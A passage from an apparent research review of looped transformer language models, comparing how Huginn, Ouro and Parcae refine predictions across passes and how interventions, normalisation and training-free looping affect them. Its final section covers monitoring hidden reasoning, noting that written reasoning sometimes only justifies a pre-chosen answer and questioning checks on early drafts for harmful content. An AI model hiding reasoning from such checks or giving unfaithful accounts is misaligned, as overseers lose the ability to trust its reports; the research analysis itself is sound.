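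Blayney and colleagues also compared the order of operations within a pass to that of ordinary language models. In an ordinary model, some layers mostly mix information between tokens, middle layers build a representation of the meaning, and the last layers mainly predict the next token. Ouro goes through a similar sequence on every pass, with attention patterns much like Llama's. Parcae's sequence matches that of a version trained with only one pass, and the looped Llama repeats the middle stages of the model it was built from. Huginn's attention doesn't match that of any ordinary model they know of, which they attribute to its unusual normalisation.

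Each pass in Ouro ends with a state that is close to a prediction of the next token. From the second pass onward, the early layers also convert this state back into a form that the middle layers can use. If each pass performed one small instruction of a program, it wouldn't need to go through all the stages of an ordinary model. This evidence fits repeated refinement better, with each pass producing a complete draft of the prediction.

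Settling also affects how a model behaves when it runs more passes than it did in training. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number, $\rho$, sets how much of the old state each pass carries forward. Apart from anything the block computes again, a sixteenth of the old state is left after two passes with $\rho = 0.25$, and all of it is left with $\rho = 1$. Beyond the training maximum of 16 passes, the model with $\rho = 0.25$ kept predicting text about equally well, while the model with $\rho = 1$ got worse and its sequence of stages drifted.

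### One program or a deeper stack

Wang and Reid used their matrices to ask whether a looped model is "one programme run repeatedly" or "a deeper transformer that happens to reuse weights". They compared how the same layer's state affects the model on different passes. A similarity of 1 means two matrices have the same effect, though the size of that effect may differ.

For Huginn, the first measurement was of the effect on the end of a nearby pass. The matrices leading to the end of pass 8 and the end of pass 12 had a similarity of 0.9991, but the similarity fell to 0.43 when the layers compared were one pass out of step. For Ouro, it was 0.885 for matching layers and 0.716 for mismatched ones. So the block does nearly the same thing on every pass, as the first description suggests.

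Wang and Reid then compared layers by their effect on Ouro's final output. The same layer on two different passes had a similarity of 0.676, slightly less than the 0.711 for all pairs of layers. By this measure, a layer's position in the whole computation matters rather than its weights, as in a deeper transformer. They conclude that both descriptions are right.

Neither result is much evidence of whether the model has learned a program in the stronger sense of carrying out successive steps. If Huginn's state has almost stopped changing by pass 8, the same weights must respond in almost the same way at pass 12, so a loop that had already finished computing would also score close to 1. In any program, an early step affects the output through more later steps than a late one does, so the second result would be unsurprising even in the SUBLEQ machine.

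### Remembering and recomputing

Wang and Reid ran Huginn for 16 passes and, partway through, replaced the loop's input with the input from a prompt that differed in one word, without altering the loop's state. If the state worked like memory, the old answer should have survived a late replacement. In all 30 runs, the output changed to the answer for the new prompt, even when only the last four passes received the new input. The old answer faded within about two passes.

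Huginn therefore seems to keep recomputing its answer from the input instead of storing it. Four passes were enough to switch to the new answer, which also suggests that the 16 passes aren't one long chain of necessary steps. However, the 30 runs came from only three pairs of nearly identical prompts, so harder questions might need more passes.

Ouro receives its input only once but can also recover an answer. Wang and Reid replaced an unspoken concept in the middle of a calculation, such as the country that a question depends on, and checked whether the answer changed to match:

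| Passes with the replacement | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |

When a replacement in pass 2 failed, the new answer typically ranked seventh at the end of that pass and 44th by the end of pass 4, while the original answer returned to first place. Later passes had recomputed the original answer from information elsewhere in the state. By contrast, the vector swap in the small state-machine networks had a lasting effect.

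Pass 2 still affects the answers. Removing a single concept from it left all 42 test answers correct, but removing the ten components that best described each state left only six correct.

A language model normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that attention can reuse them when processing later ones. A standard looped model stores a separate set for each pass, so more passes take more memory, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro can generate text with only the last pass's set. Its GSM8K score stayed at 79%, but fell to 19% with only the first pass's set. The finished states of the tokens Ouro has already generated can therefore supply nearly all the information needed from them to generate new ones. However, sharing one set while Ouro processed the prompt lowered the score by more than ten points.

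### Changing the connection between passes

Ouro normalises its state at the end of every pass, while Huginn applies its equivalent step only after the loop ends. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) removed the normalisation between Ouro's passes but kept it before the output. The change makes no difference when Ouro runs only one pass.

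In tests on true-or-false logic circuits, where guessing gives 50%, the original Ouro-2.6B got 64% right with four passes and still got 58% with 32. The modified model got 50% with two passes, 6% with three and none with four or more. A score of zero means the model had stopped answering "true" or "false" at all. Its state stayed about the same size, so runaway growth wasn't the cause.

This seems to show that the loop needs normalisation, but training small models from scratch gave the opposite result. All of them trained with four passes, with 16 runs of each kind:

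| Passes | Trained with normalisation between passes | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 79% |
| 2 | 71% | 95% |
| 4 | 96% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 77% | 99.7% |
| 32 | 58% | 93% |

Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that a model needs to run with the same kind of loop it was trained with. When they removed normalisation from the models trained with it, retraining the output layer alone recovered about a third of the lost accuracy, and retraining the block's last layer as well recovered all of it. The end of the block and the output layer had adapted to a particular form of state, so a loop can fail even if most of its computation is intact.

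They also compared three networks that each used 24 layers in training: six layers with four passes, 12 with two, and an ordinary network with 24 layers and one pass. The looped networks did better when all three ran for 32 passes, with 91% and 84% right against 49%, but that was eight times the first network's training number and 32 times the ordinary one's. When each ran for eight times its own training number, the networks got 91%, 92% and 83%, and six runs of each weren't enough to establish a difference. On a task that involved following pointers, the looped network kept an advantage, at 96% against 74% for the ordinary one.

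### Looping an ordinary model

An ordinary network can thus repeat its whole stack of layers eight times and still get most answers right, though this one was small and had learned a single task. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) loops a few middle layers of ordinary pretrained language models, such as Qwen3 and Llama, without any retraining.

Simply running those layers again usually made the models worse. Chen and colleagues got better results by taking several smaller steps. If $g$ is the group of layers and $K$ is the number of repetitions, each repetition moves only part of the way towards the layers' output:

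$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}\left(g(x_k) - x_k\right)$$

Suppose the state is a single number and a group of layers always moves it halfway to 10. Starting from 0, applying the group once gives 5, and the later layers were trained on values near 5. Applying it twice gives 7.5. Two half-size steps give 2.5 and then about 4.4, which is much closer to 5.

The full method improved Qwen3-4B-Instruct by 2.6 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On a smaller Qwen3 model, taking two half-size steps through four middle layers raised the average over 16 tasks by 0.55 points. Repeating six layers lowered the average by 0.82 points, and repeating all 28 layers lowered it by almost 28 points.

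The method works by keeping the state close to where one application of the middle layers would have taken it, as refinement predicts. If those layers contained one step of a reusable program, running them again at full strength should advance the calculation. The test can't rule out reusable routines, because the later layers may fail to use a state that has advanced. Training can overcome this mismatch. The looped Llama in Blayney and colleagues' study started as an ordinary model and learned to repeat its middle layers through further training.

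### Stored state in ordinary models

Ordinary models hold intermediate results for later layers to use. Wang and Reid also replaced unspoken concepts in layers 24 to 48 of Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers with separate weights. The answer changed to match the new concept in 42% of 192 trials, about as often as in Ouro. This is evidence that a model trained on ordinary text stores state, but it doesn't show that different layers use the same routine.

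The clearest algorithms have been found in models trained on a specific task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas trained transformers, including pretrained language models, to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. Using probes and patching, they found two methods. One resembles the doubling method for cups. The other works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then combines groups in a similar way.

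Zhang and colleagues' looped networks instead worked through such sequences from left to right. An untied model can learn an organised algorithm without a loop, but it has to store the routine for each round in different layers. These models were trained on the swaps themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that predicting ordinary text produces the same algorithm.

### Reading a model's hidden reasoning

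A looped model can do more of its reasoning in internal states that people can't read as they would written reasoning. Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning in this way could be easier to trust, because written reasoning sometimes only justifies an answer that the model has already chosen. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a probe could predict the eventual answer almost perfectly before the written reasoning had any effect.

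Ouro, by contrast, often changes its answer between passes. Zhu and colleagues asked it whether pairs of questions from Quora meant the same thing. Only 361 of its 1,000 answers after the second pass matched those after the fourth. The researchers take this as a sign that the later passes contribute to the decision.

The later passes clearly change the answer, but that doesn't show that the words decoded after each pass faithfully describe the reasons. Random yes-or-no guesses would match the final answers about half the time, so a 36% match suggests that the second pass leans towards one answer and the fourth towards the other. A shift in bias could produce this without any reasoning about the questions.

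Zhu and colleagues also propose checking the model's early drafts for harmful content before it finishes, because they consider an early pass a reliable guide to the final output. Their own experiment gives a reason to doubt this, since it depends on the early and final answers differing. Researchers would have to measure how often harmful content first appears in the last pass before relying on such a check.

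Better lenses may not solve the problem. Wang and Reid point out that the Jacobian lens detects only what is affecting the model's next token. It can't distinguish a fact or plan the model is holding for later from one the model doesn't have.
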